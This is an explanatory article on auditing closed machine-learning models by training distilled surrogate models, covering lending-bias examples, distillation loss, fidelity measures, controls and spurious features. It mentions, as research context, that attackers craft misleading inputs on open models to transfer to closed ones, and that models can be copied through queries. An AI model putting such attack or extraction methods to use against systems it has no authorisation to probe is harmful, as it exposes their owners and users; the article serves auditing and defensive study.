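# Using distilled surrogate models to find and confirm flaws in the original model

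## How do you audit a model by training an imitation of it?

An AI audit is a structured search for problems in a model, often by people outside the company that built it. When auditors cannot see inside the model (the *original*), they can train a second model (the *surrogate*) to imitate its outputs, look for flaws in the surrogate, and then check whether the original shares them. Machine-learning papers mostly call the two models the teacher and the student, respectively. The approach depends on the surrogate learning the original's mistakes along with its correct answers, which does not always happen.

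In lending, for example, the scoring model and its training data stay with the lender, but outsiders can still fill in a web form and get back an interest rate or a refusal. KPBS (2020) reported that an advocacy group filed dozens of online applications with Upstart, a lender that takes education into account. Each application described a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, and only the college changed. According to Protect Borrowers' *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), a graduate of Howard, a historically black university, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University.

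That test settled one question the group had thought of in advance. A flaw can also depend on a combination of job, postcode and loan size that nobody thinks to try, and a few dozen applications will probably miss it. Auditors can use a surrogate to find such combinations to test.

### The four steps

The auditor first makes up a large number of applicants, sends each one to the lender's system and records the answers. These applicants are the *distillation data*, the inputs on which the surrogate learns to match the original. Auditors can't always query the original, but they can sometimes use existing records instead. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) audited the lending platform Lending Club from a public file of loans that the company had already rated, without querying its model.

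Next the auditor trains the surrogate to predict the lender's answer for each applicant, regardless of whether the borrower went on to repay. If the lender wrongly marks down graduates of one college, a good surrogate has to mark them down too.

The auditor then searches the surrogate for possible flaws. They can change one field at a time across a million invented applicants, or use an algorithm to find small edits that change the score a lot. Each possible flaw is specific enough to test. For example, the auditor might find that moving an applicant from college A to college B, with everything else fixed, adds half a point to the interest rate.

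Finally, the auditor tests every suspected flaw on the original model, because the earlier steps can only suggest flaws. In the college example, the auditor submits matched pairs of applications to the lender, with enough pairs to rule out chance. Protect Borrowers ran the same test by hand.

Even when a surrogate looks faithful, the flaws found with it still need to be checked on the original. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave a language model, GPT-6 Astra, only query access to 32 models that predict whether stroke patients will die or lose their independence within six months. Of these models, 24 contained a planted flaw. For each model, GPT-6 Astra listed problems and wrote out a surrogate formula, rather than training a surrogate as the next part describes. On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6%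 of the variation in the originals' scores, and the lists included the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check on the original, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set. For 15% of the 1,089, they could not find the reported problem in the original at all.

A surrogate is useful to an auditor mainly because it provides gradients. A gradient measures, for each part of the input, how much the output would change if that part changed slightly, so it can guide a search towards inputs that push the output the wrong way. Computing an exact gradient requires access to the model's internals, which the auditor has for the surrogate but not for the original. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) judge gradient-guided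 search much more effective than unguided search on image models. They add that many attackers of closed models already work this way, building a misleading input on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

Queries to the surrogate are also free and unlimited, whereas a lender can notice and block someone who files ten thousand applications. And the auditor can choose a surrogate that a person can read, such as a short decision tree. But it is hard to get both readability and useful gradients. A decision tree's output moves in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a neural network with useful gradients is about as unreadable as the original.

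### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. When the output is a single number, such as a risk score, the training can minimise the average squared difference between the two models' scores, as Tan and colleagues did. There is more to copy when the original picks among several answers.

Suppose the lender's model chooses between approving an application, sending it to a human reviewer and refusing it. Inside, the model computes a raw score for each answer, called a *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

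pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Raising it divides every logit by a larger number before the conversion, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The probabilities are the *soft labels*. The *hard label* is only the answer that comes out on top. For an applicant with logits of 4, 2 and 0:

| | Approve | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
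| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The surrogate learns by minimising the distillation loss, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. For one input it is

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p stands for the original's probabilities and q for the surrogate's, both at temperature T. Training averages this over the distillation data. The loss is lowest when q equals p. The factor T² is there because raising the temperature shrinks the gradients by about that much, and multiplying by it keeps the strength of the training signal roughly steady. Once training ends, the surrogate runs at a temperature of 1. At very high temperatures the procedure comes down to matching the logits themselves by squared error (after subtracting each model's average logit for that input).

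Suppose a surrogate gets this applicant's approval probability exactly right but swaps the probabilities of review and refusal, so that it treats the applicant as a near-refusal when the original treated them as a near-review. With hard labels, the loss is 0.143 with or without the swap. With soft labels, the swap adds 0.20 to the loss at T = 1 and 0.97 at T = 4. An auditor who wants to know which applicants come close to refusal, and why, needs a surrogate trained to match these small probabilities.

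Soft labels can carry information about kinds of input that the auditor never sent. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that reads handwritten digits, and removed every 3 from the distillation data. The surrogate still classified 87% of the test 3s correctly, and 98.6% after they raised a single number in it, its bias towards answering "3". It could learn about 3s because the original's soft labels indicated which 2s and 8s looked a bit like a 3.

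One piece of Hinton and colleagues' advice is wrong for an audit. They recommend adding a second term to the loss, with a low weight, that rewards the surrogate for the *correct* answer. An auditor is looking for the original's mistakes, and this term trains the surrogate to fix them. The term suits someone who wants an accurate small model, because a small model cannot match a large one perfectly and they found it helpful for its errors to lean towards the truth. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies *fidelity*, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's, right or wrong, and sets the weight of that term to zero in its main experiments.

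The method comes from two lines of research, one on understanding neural networks and one on making models smaller. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) belongs to the first. Its algorithm, TREPAN, queried a network and grew a decision tree from the answers, making more queries wherever the tree needed more examples. On four tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil began the second line by running unlabelled data through a large collection of models and training one small network on the resulting scores. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that these small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. It also says that a perfect mimic makes "exactly the same predictions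 and mistakes" as the model it copies, which is the ideal an audit relies on. Hinton and colleagues credited Caruana's group, added the temperature and named the technique distillation. A survey of AI safety methods, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), lists surrogates among the tools for checking that someone else's closed model complies with the rules.

### How much the auditor can see

Which version of the method is open to an auditor depends on what the original's owner hands over.

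| What the auditor gets | At the lender | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A file of past outputs | Ratings of last year's loans | Training a surrogate, but no tests on new inputs |
| Hard labels | "Approved" or "refused" for any application | Training and testing, at a high cost in queries |
| Soft labels or logits | The probabilities behind each decision | The full distillation loss, with fewer queries |
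| Weights | The model itself | Gradients of the original, so a surrogate helps mainly with readability |

Casper and colleagues use the common names for these levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, white-box access means seeing everything in the model, and grey-box access is anything in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts logits and output log-probabilities as grey-box, and reports that developers often limit outside evaluators to black-box access. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the probabilities, since they can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. So the auditor of a large language model may well have to work from hard labels, which in that setting means the text the model produced.

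Black-box access is still worth having. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because the answers are direct evidence about the system in use, and because an AI system can easily be tested many times, unlike a human hiring manager. But Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can prove a black box free of faults without further assumptions. Using a surrogate doesn't remove this limit, because the surrogate is trained only on the original's answers to a finite number of queries.

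### Flaws and where they come from

Many of the flaws that auditors look for involve a *spurious feature*, which is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Suppose a lender's past applicants from one partner website repaid unusually well because the website screened them, but the screening has since stopped. A model trained on the old records will still favour applicants from that website. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions "shortcuts".

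Formal definitions of shortcut learning exist, but the field has not settled on one, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a clear one, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part gives during training, but adds none when the model is in use.

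The website example fits that definition exactly, but other cases fit less well. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to stop using a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The variable is the average rate of loan defaults associated with an applicant's college (*Disparate Impact Lives*, by the law firm Paul Hastings). The state alleged that it led to unequal approval rates and loan terms. The variable may still have predicted defaults well. The objection is that other students' defaults are a poor reason to charge this applicant more, which no test of predictive power can settle. Someone has to decide what counts as a valid reason before this kind of audit can start.

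Once a surrogate shows a flaw, three claims are easy to run together.

- The surrogate has the flaw. The auditor can establish this by examining the surrogate.
- The original has the flaw. Only evidence from the original can show this.
- The surrogate got the flaw from the original. This is a claim about cause, and it needs a comparison with some other model.

If the surrogate charges Howard graduates more but matched applications show that the lender does not, the surrogate has a *surrogate-only flaw*. The distillation data may have included too few Howard graduates for the surrogate to generalize well to them. Or the lender's model may rely on income, and the invented applicants from Howard happened to have lower incomes, so the surrogate learned to use the college instead.

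Now suppose the lender does charge them more. The lender is accountable for that, however the surrogate acquired the same pattern. The match alone does not prove that the surrogate has an *inherited flaw*, meaning one it has because it imitated the original. If both models were built from the same publicly available pretrained network, for instance, each could have acquired the bias from that network.

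To tell these apart, the auditor trains a *reference model* that does the same task without imitating the original and is otherwise as similar to the surrogate as possible. In the Lending Club audit, the reference model was the same type as the surrogate and was trained on the same loans, but to predict actual defaults rather than the company's ratings. If the reference model shows the flaw as strongly as the surrogate does, imitation probably didn't cause the surrogate's flaw. Stanton and colleagues use a closer control, a second surrogate distilled in the same way from a different, independently trained original.

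An auditor who has confirmed a flaw in the lender's system can report it without knowing the cause, but the cause affects how useful the surrogate is. If surrogates mostly show flaws that any model trained for the task would show, the auditor could have searched a reference model instead and avoided the queries needed to train a surrogate. Finding no flaws in a surrogate would also be hardly any evidence about the original.

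## How closely does a surrogate match the original?

Researchers usually measure fidelity with two numbers. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate's top answer is the same as the original's, so it needs only hard labels. *Average KL divergence* compares all the probabilities. For one input it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p and q are again the original's and the surrogate's probabilities, and the auditor averages it over the test inputs. It is zero when the two match exactly. At a temperature of 1, it is also the amount by which the distillation loss exceeds its lowest possible value. For the surrogate that swapped the lender's probabilities for review and refusal, that amount was 0.20, yet top-1 agreement treats the applicant as a perfect match.

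Neither number depends on what the right answer is. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three things that someone copying a model through queries might want:

- Accuracy: the copy gives correct answers.
- Fidelity: the copy gives the original's answers, mistakes included, on inputs drawn from some chosen source.
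- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

Functional equivalence would be ideal for an audit, but it is rarely achievable. Jagielski and colleagues prove that copying some networks exactly takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. They recovered the weights of networks with a single hidden layer, but needed very precise logits to do it. Auditors of larger models have to settle for fidelity, and a surrogate with a high fidelity score can still differ from the original in many ways.

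In one experiment, the original was right on 95.75% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The surrogate was trained on the original's answers for 4,000 images, plus many unlabelled images. It was right on 93.3% of the test images and agreed with the original on 94.0%. The two models were therefore both right on at most 93.3% of the images, and gave the same wrong answer on at least 0.7%. Since the original was wrong on 4.25% of the images, the surrogate could have repeated as few as a sixth of its mistakes or more than half of them.

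Fidelity also depends on which inputs the auditor tests. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten surrogates on one clothing classifier's answers, varying only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. The surrogates agreed with each other 93.4% of the time on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images edited to mislead the original, and 60.2% on random noise. Wherever two surrogates disagree, at least one of them differs from the original. This is a problem for auditors because a search for flaws tends to end up at unusual inputs.

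### The 2021 experiments

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a distilled surrogate can match the original under favourable conditions, often using the same design for both. The original in their easiest case was LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits. They trained it on only 200 images so that it would make plenty of mistakes, and it was right on 84% to 86% of test images. They then distilled it into a network of the same design, using the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard digit set, and up to 700,000 more from a larger collection. With enough images, agreement passed 99%. Since the original was wrong at least 14% of the time, the surrogate must have repeated more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

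They then moved to CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and to ResNet-56, a much deeper network. The surrogate again had the same design as the original. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they doubled the distillation data by adding 50,000 synthetic images. The extra data raised fidelity but lowered the surrogate's accuracy, which had been higher than the original's. A surrogate can only be more accurate than the original if it copies it imperfectly.

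An original made of five networks, with their probabilities averaged, was easier to match. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the distillation images for it. Blending pairs of images at a temperature of 4 worked best, giving about 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for plain crops and flips at the same temperature. Mixing in random noise or photos of house numbers did worse than the basic recipe. Agreement was similar for single-network originals on other data, at 85.5% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 86.5% on film reviews.

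#### The control

Even 86% agreement overstates how much the surrogate copied. Two models that are right on 95% and 75% of inputs must agree on at least 70% of them, even if neither learned from the other. Improving the weaker model usually raises agreement further, again without copying.

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a surrogate matches its original because it copied that model or because it is good at the task. They took their second surrogate, which was distilled from a different original, and measured how often its predictions matched the *first* original's. If they match as often as the first surrogate's do, the match comes from both surrogates being good at the task. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the second surrogate often matched the first original nearly as well as the surrogate trained to imitate it did.

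The useful measure for an auditor is therefore the difference between the two surrogates' agreement with the original. If the surrogate agrees with the original 86% of the time and the control 84%, only two percentage points of the surrogate's agreement are specific to this original.

#### Why the match was poor

A surrogate can match the original poorly because it is too small, because the distillation data are inadequate, or because training fails to find a good match even though one exists. Stanton and colleagues found little evidence that size was the problem. Fidelity was low even when the surrogate had the same design as the original, and doubling the surrogate's depth raised fidelity by only two or three points when the original was a group of networks.

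The data mattered somewhat more. When data are limited, several surrogates can fit them equally well but differ on other inputs. But training the surrogate on more images, or on images the original had not trained on, improved agreement only slightly, and the best agreement remained around 85%.

Optimisation, the process of adjusting the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss, was a better explanation for the mismatch. The surrogates often failed to match the original even on the distillation data. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on that data was 79% after 300 passes through it and 83% after 5,000. In one case, heavy changes to the images lowered this agreement to 60%. Yet those same changes gave better agreement on test images than some milder ones, so a surrogate that fits its distillation data less closely isn't necessarily a worse copy.

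In this setting a perfect solution certainly exists, since the original's own weights would do. Stanton and colleagues therefore started the surrogate part of the way there, at

λ × (the original's final weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

and trained it as usual. At λ = 0.25 or less, training settled on a worse solution with a lot of disagreement. At λ = 0.375, agreement on the distillation data jumped to nearly 100%. So the surrogate could represent the original's behaviour, and the training procedure could reach it, but only from close by.

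An auditor without access to the weights can't do this. A weaker version is to start the surrogate from the weights the original had before training. This didn't raise test agreement, which was 77.1% with the shared start and 77.2% with a random one. A shared start does matter for the hidden traits discussed in a later part.

### Stricter controls

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison with more than 4,000 image, sound and text models. One control was a model with the same starting weights as the surrogate. The benefit of imitation was often tiny. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the control's top answer differed from the original's on 15.3% of test images, and the surrogate's differed on 15.1%.

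That original had fitted its training data almost perfectly, and the surrogate learned from the same data. The original's labels for those images were nearly identical to the true ones, so they gave the surrogate very little information specific to the original. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the original on heavily altered images, it no longer fitted them perfectly, and the surrogate now matched it clearly better than the control did. The surrogate differed from the original on 13.6% of test images, and the control on 19.6%.

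Stanton and colleagues had found something similar when they split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the original on one half. Distilling on the other half gave higher fidelity than reusing the training half. An auditor who can choose should therefore favour distillation data from outside the original's training set.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured agreement separately on inputs the original got right and inputs it got wrong. For a small text model trained on Shakespeare, imitation raised agreement by up to 10 points where the original was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. They read this as a bias towards copying errors. I would discount that somewhat, because a competent control already agrees with most of the original's correct answers, so agreement has more room to rise on the wrong ones. Whatever the cause, the gain on errors is what matters for an audit.

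### Language models

An auditor can compare a language model's final answers, next tokens (the word pieces it produces one at a time) or whole passages of reasoning with those of its surrogate. The same surrogate can seem much closer to the original on one of these than on another.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from the open Qwen and LLaMA families on maths, commonsense and instruction-following tasks. They also trained the same small models as baselines. Distilling an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a 1-billion-parameter one raised their agreement on final answers from 62.5% to 71.5% on simple arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, agreement rose only from 12.7% to 14.0%, so the surrogate barely matched the original there.

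They also tested whether performance correlated with agreement. They found no statistically significant correlation on all eight commonsense test sets and four of the six maths sets, and a negative correlation on the other two maths sets. "Performance" here probably means how much distillation improved the surrogate rather than its final accuracy, since two models that both score above 95% must agree on most questions. If so, a jump in accuracy after distillation is poor evidence that the surrogate has copied the original.

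A surrogate can give the same answer as the original but reason differently. Ramesh and colleagues compared the models' written steps using BLEU, a machine-translation metric that measures phrase overlap. Distillation increased the overlap, but the overlap did not predict performance. In one of their examples, the two models reached the same correct answer by entirely different steps. In another, the steps matched, but the surrogate then miscalculated 28 times 4 as 56. An auditor therefore can't assume that the surrogate's explanation of an answer also explains why the original gives it.

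Newer and larger models show the same problem. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares two surrogates with their original, the large language model Kimi K3, on 5,000 chemical reactions. The original solved 57% of them, the smaller surrogate 43%, and the larger surrogate 80%.

| | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate failed, where the original failed | 64% | 34% |
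| Surrogate failed, where the original succeeded | 52% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it measures whether the models succeed on the same reactions, but not whether they make the same mistake when both fail. For the smaller surrogate, the original's failure on a reaction is a weak predictor of whether the surrogate will fail too. The larger surrogate agrees with the original more, but it also solves two-thirds of the reactions that the original fails on. That is a good result for a chemist, but an auditor searching this surrogate would miss most of the original's failures.

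A surrogate for an agent has more chances to diverge from the original because agents work through a task in many steps. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The surrogate used all the types of action that the original did, but it shared only about a fifth of the original's patterns of tool use ("tool signatures"), whether or not it solved the task.

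Average KL can include differences that an auditor may not care about. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), distilling a model that answers questions about charts cut the average KL per token from 0.47 to 0.23. In the example shown, most of the remaining difference was spread thinly across tokens, and the largest difference was in a choice of wording. The average also depends heavily on the task. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports values from 0.145 to 1.087 for one pair of Gemma models across seven test sets. Both papers use *reverse* KL, which swaps p and q in the formula and gives different numbers, so an auditor has to state the direction as well as the inputs.

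### How an average hides a flaw

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses all graduates of one college, who make up 1% of applicants. A surrogate that approves all of these graduates but matches the lender on everyone else has 99% agreement, and it misses the flaw. Another surrogate might refuse all of them but disagree with the lender on 14% of applicants for unrelated reasons. It would lead the auditor to the flaw, even though its agreement is only 86%.

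More generally, if overall agreement is A and a group makes up a share f of the test inputs, agreement within the group can be as low as 1 − (1 − A)/f, or zero if that is negative. The table gives this worst case.

| Overall agreement | Group is 1% of inputs | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| 86% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 72% |

At the 86% average agreement that Stanton and colleagues reached, a surrogate could still disagree with the original on every input in a group that makes up less than 14% of the total. Such complete disagreement may be unlikely for a group chosen at random, but flaws often involve unusual combinations of features, and the surrogate's training data contains the fewest examples of these.

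Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced nearly this situation in *ErrOPD*. They trained language models to stop after the seventh item about 20% of the time when writing a list of eight. They then distilled these models into surrogates that almost never made this error. In their method, the surrogate generates its own outputs, and the original's probabilities provide the training signal at every token.

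The outcome depended on the direction of the KL divergence in the training loss. With forward KL, the one defined above, the surrogates' error rate rose by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps. With reverse KL it rose by less than 0.05 points, although the surrogates moved towards the original overall. Reverse KL adjusts each token roughly in proportion to the probability the surrogate already gives it, so a token the surrogate almost never picks hardly changes. With longer training, some but not all of the reverse-KL surrogates learned the error.

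Neither standard measure, top-1 agreement or average KL divergence, would reveal that the surrogate lacks the original's error. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, the original stops a list early with probability 0.2 and the surrogate with probability 0.0007. Both models' top choice is to continue the list, so they agree on top-1. The KL divergence at that point is large, about 0.95, but such points made up only 0.6% of the tokens in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, so missing the error would add less than 0.006 to the average.

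Auditors can also miss an error if they test a language model by always taking the most likely token. With the Qwen3 models, surrogates that *had* acquired the error looked almost flawless under that test, because stopping early was never the most likely choice. The error appeared only when Li and colleagues sampled outputs at random according to the model's probabilities.

### What an auditor should report

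Overall agreement is still worth reporting, because a very low figure is a good reason to distrust the surrogate. It should be measured on inputs outside the distillation data, with separate figures for ordinary inputs and for the edited or invented ones that the auditor will search. If the original's probabilities are available, the auditor should also report average KL. For language models, *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds intermediate measures, such as how highly the surrogate ranks the original's top token. Agreement on the distillation data is also useful, because it helps to distinguish a failure of training from a failure to generalise.

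All of these figures need a control for comparison. An outside auditor rarely has another lender's model to distil, so a reference model is the practical choice.

The most important figure for an audit is the share of the original's errors on which the surrogate gives the same wrong answer, compared with the same share for the control. Calculating it requires the right answers, which may not exist in lending because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In that case, the auditor can report agreement for each subgroup of interest, such as graduates of each college, and check whether changing only the college moves both models' scores by a similar amount. For a language model, the equivalent is how often each model makes a given error across many sampled outputs.

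Measuring agreement within a subgroup requires enough cases. A random test set of 2,000 applicants contains about 20 from a group that makes up 1% of applicants. If the surrogate matches the original on 15 of those 20, agreement is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. With 200 cases and the same rate, the interval narrows to roughly 69% to 81%. Extra members of small groups are therefore worth some of the query budget.

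None of this covers a flaw that the auditor has not thought of, since there is no subgroup to measure. As a precaution, the auditor can train several surrogates on the same answers with different random seeds, as Jagielski and colleagues did, without querying the original again. Where the surrogates disagree about a suspected flaw, at least some of them are wrong, and the auditor can send those inputs to the original first.

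## When does matching outputs force a surrogate to use the same features?

A surrogate can match the original on every input in the distillation data and still use different features. For linear models, which add up an input's features with fixed weights, simple algebra shows when this can happen. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the linear case to explain why soft labels reveal so much about the original.

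A linear model with m features and a constant chooses between two answers according to whether its score is positive. A correct label fixes only the sign of the score, so it gives one inequality in the weights. Many sets of weights satisfy a finite list of inequalities, so two models trained on the same correct labels can rely on different features. The original's exact score gives an equation instead. If m + 1 inputs give independent equations, the only solution is the original's weights. Soft labels work as well as scores here because the probability of one answer determines the score.

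### An example with two features

Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a score of 2c + s and approves those with a positive score. The valid feature c is 1 if the applicant's income covers the repayments and −1 if it doesn't. The spurious feature s is 1 if the application came through the partner website that no longer screens applicants, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose s equals c for everyone in the distillation data. The original gives a score of 3 to applicants from the website and −3 to the rest. Any surrogate that scores applicants by ac + bs matches the original exactly on this data whenever a + b = 3. Their scores can differ only when c and s differ, as with an applicant who has enough income but applied directly (c = 1, s = −1).

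| | Weight on c | Weight on s | Score for the direct applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate without the flaw | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Surrogate with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Surrogate that uses only the website | 0 | 3 | −3 |

A million more applicants of the same two kinds would not help, because they would all repeat the equation a + b = 3. An original with weights (3, 0), which has no flaw, would produce the same distillation data. We therefore cannot tell whether the original has the flaw by checking whether the surrogate does.

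Adding the direct applicant, with the original's score of 1, gives a second equation, a − b = 1. The only solution to both equations is a = 2 and b = 1.

The applicant's hard label, "approved", would show only that a is greater than b. The weights (3, 0) satisfy that, and so do (2, −1), which penalise the website. When c and s are always 1 or −1, the original's decision always follows c, so its hard labels give no evidence of the flaw.

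Hard labels reveal more when the auditor can test inputs close to the point where the decision changes. Suppose c can take fractional values, and the lender refuses a direct applicant with c = 0.4 but approves one with c = 0.6. Those two decisions place b/a between 0.4 and 0.6, and further queries narrow the range around the true value of 0.5.

Without the direct applicant, the training procedure determines which of the perfectly matching sets of weights the surrogate learns. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) works this out for a linear surrogate trained by gradient descent from zero weights. The surrogate recovers the original's weights if the data cover every direction. Otherwise, it ends at the closest point to them within the directions the data cover, which is (1.5, 1.5) in the example.

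That point depends on the units, which are arbitrary. Suppose the file codes the website as 10 and −10. The same original then has weights (2, 0.1), and the same training gives the surrogate weights of about (0.03, 0.30). Nearly all of the surrogate's score now comes from the website, and the surrogate gives the direct applicant −2.9.

### Separating features that nobody suspects yet

The distillation data therefore have to include inputs on which the suspected feature and the valid one differ. But auditors often train a surrogate because they don't know which feature to suspect.

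When the input is a form, the auditor can fill in every field independently at random. With 30 numerical or yes/no fields, 31 inputs in general position are enough to identify a linear model. A model that also allows interactions between any two fields has 466 unknown weights, and adding three-way interactions raises that to 4,526. Random filling also creates impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, whom the lender may reject outright. An auditor who has only a file of past loans can't vary the fields, and so can't separate the effects of features that always occurred together in the file.

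An auditor can vary many features of a text at once by paraphrasing it. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write five paraphrases of each text in their distillation data, changing features such as formality, sentence structure and length while keeping the meaning. Kannangara and Dutta then tested the surrogates on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is a misleading clue to whether one sentence follows from the other. Adding the paraphrases raised a small DeBERTa model's accuracy from 52.3% to 61.0%, but a Qwen model's only from 51.7% to 52.8%. Paraphrasing also leaves some spurious features in place, such as the name of a college in an application, which every faithful paraphrase would keep.

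Kannangara and Dutta want a surrogate that ignores surface cues, so their full method gives less weight to texts on which the original model's answer changes between paraphrases. An auditor should give these texts more weight, because the original may be relying on surface cues there.

Disagreements between several surrogates can also reveal gaps in the data. Gradient descent never changes a linear surrogate's weights in a direction the data don't cover, so surrogates with different starting weights still differ in that direction after training. This check is less reliable for deep networks, because the surrogates may all rely on the same feature.

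### Decision boundaries in deep networks

Ojha and colleagues also explain the linear argument geometrically. A model's decision boundary is where its answer changes from one class to another. A hard label shows which side of the boundary an input is on, while a soft label also shows how far away the boundary is. If you draw a circle around each input with that distance as its radius, the surrogate's boundary has to touch every circle, which leaves little room for a different boundary.

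Ojha and colleagues tested whether this carries over to networks that read handwritten digits. They trained the original on plain greyscale digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits on patches of photos, then distilled it using only the greyscale ones. They compared two networks' boundaries by picking three images, having both networks classify points on the plane through them, and measuring how much the resulting regions overlapped. A score of 1 means identical regions, and the table gives averages over 50 planes.

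| Test images | Network trained without the original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.911 | 0.934 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Photo backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 |

The linear argument doesn't predict the large gain on coloured digits. Greyscale images never vary in colour, so in a linear model they would leave the weights for colour differences undetermined. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the original had learned to rely on shape, and that the surrogate learned this from the original's scores.

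Some of the gain may come from the surrogate's accuracy rather than from copying, since it also classified coloured digits better than the other network did. Stanton and colleagues' control would help separate these two explanations. At 0.671, the surrogate could still miss a flaw that depends on colour.

### Preference for simple features

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, effectively ran the two-feature example on photos. The original models could tell five kinds of wading bird apart almost perfectly. In the distillation photos, the researchers pasted a handwritten digit into one corner, always using the same digit for the same kind of bird. In the test photos, they chose the digit at random. The table shows the share of test photos each model got right. Guessing would give 20%.

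| Original → surrogate | Original | Surrogate, no photos with digits | Surrogate, half with digits | Surrogate, all with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

The originals' figures are for test photos that all had digits, so the originals were clearly not relying on the digits. Only the surrogates relied on them, so the flaw is not in the originals. Soft labels did not prevent it, even though the digit alone could not predict the original's confidence in each photo. When Chormai and colleagues also trained surrogates to match the original's hidden layers, the best method reached 58% to 86% in the hardest condition. An auditor with black-box access can't use that method.

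*Simplicity bias* is the tendency to learn the easier of two predictive features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photos of a car or truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the photo didn't change its predictions.

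Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the bias as a trade-off between the cost of learning a feature and how much it improves predictions. In their theory, training on N examples selects the model p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and D(p) is its average KL divergence, in bits, from the true probabilities. A network should therefore switch from a simple feature to a more complex and more predictive one when

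N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

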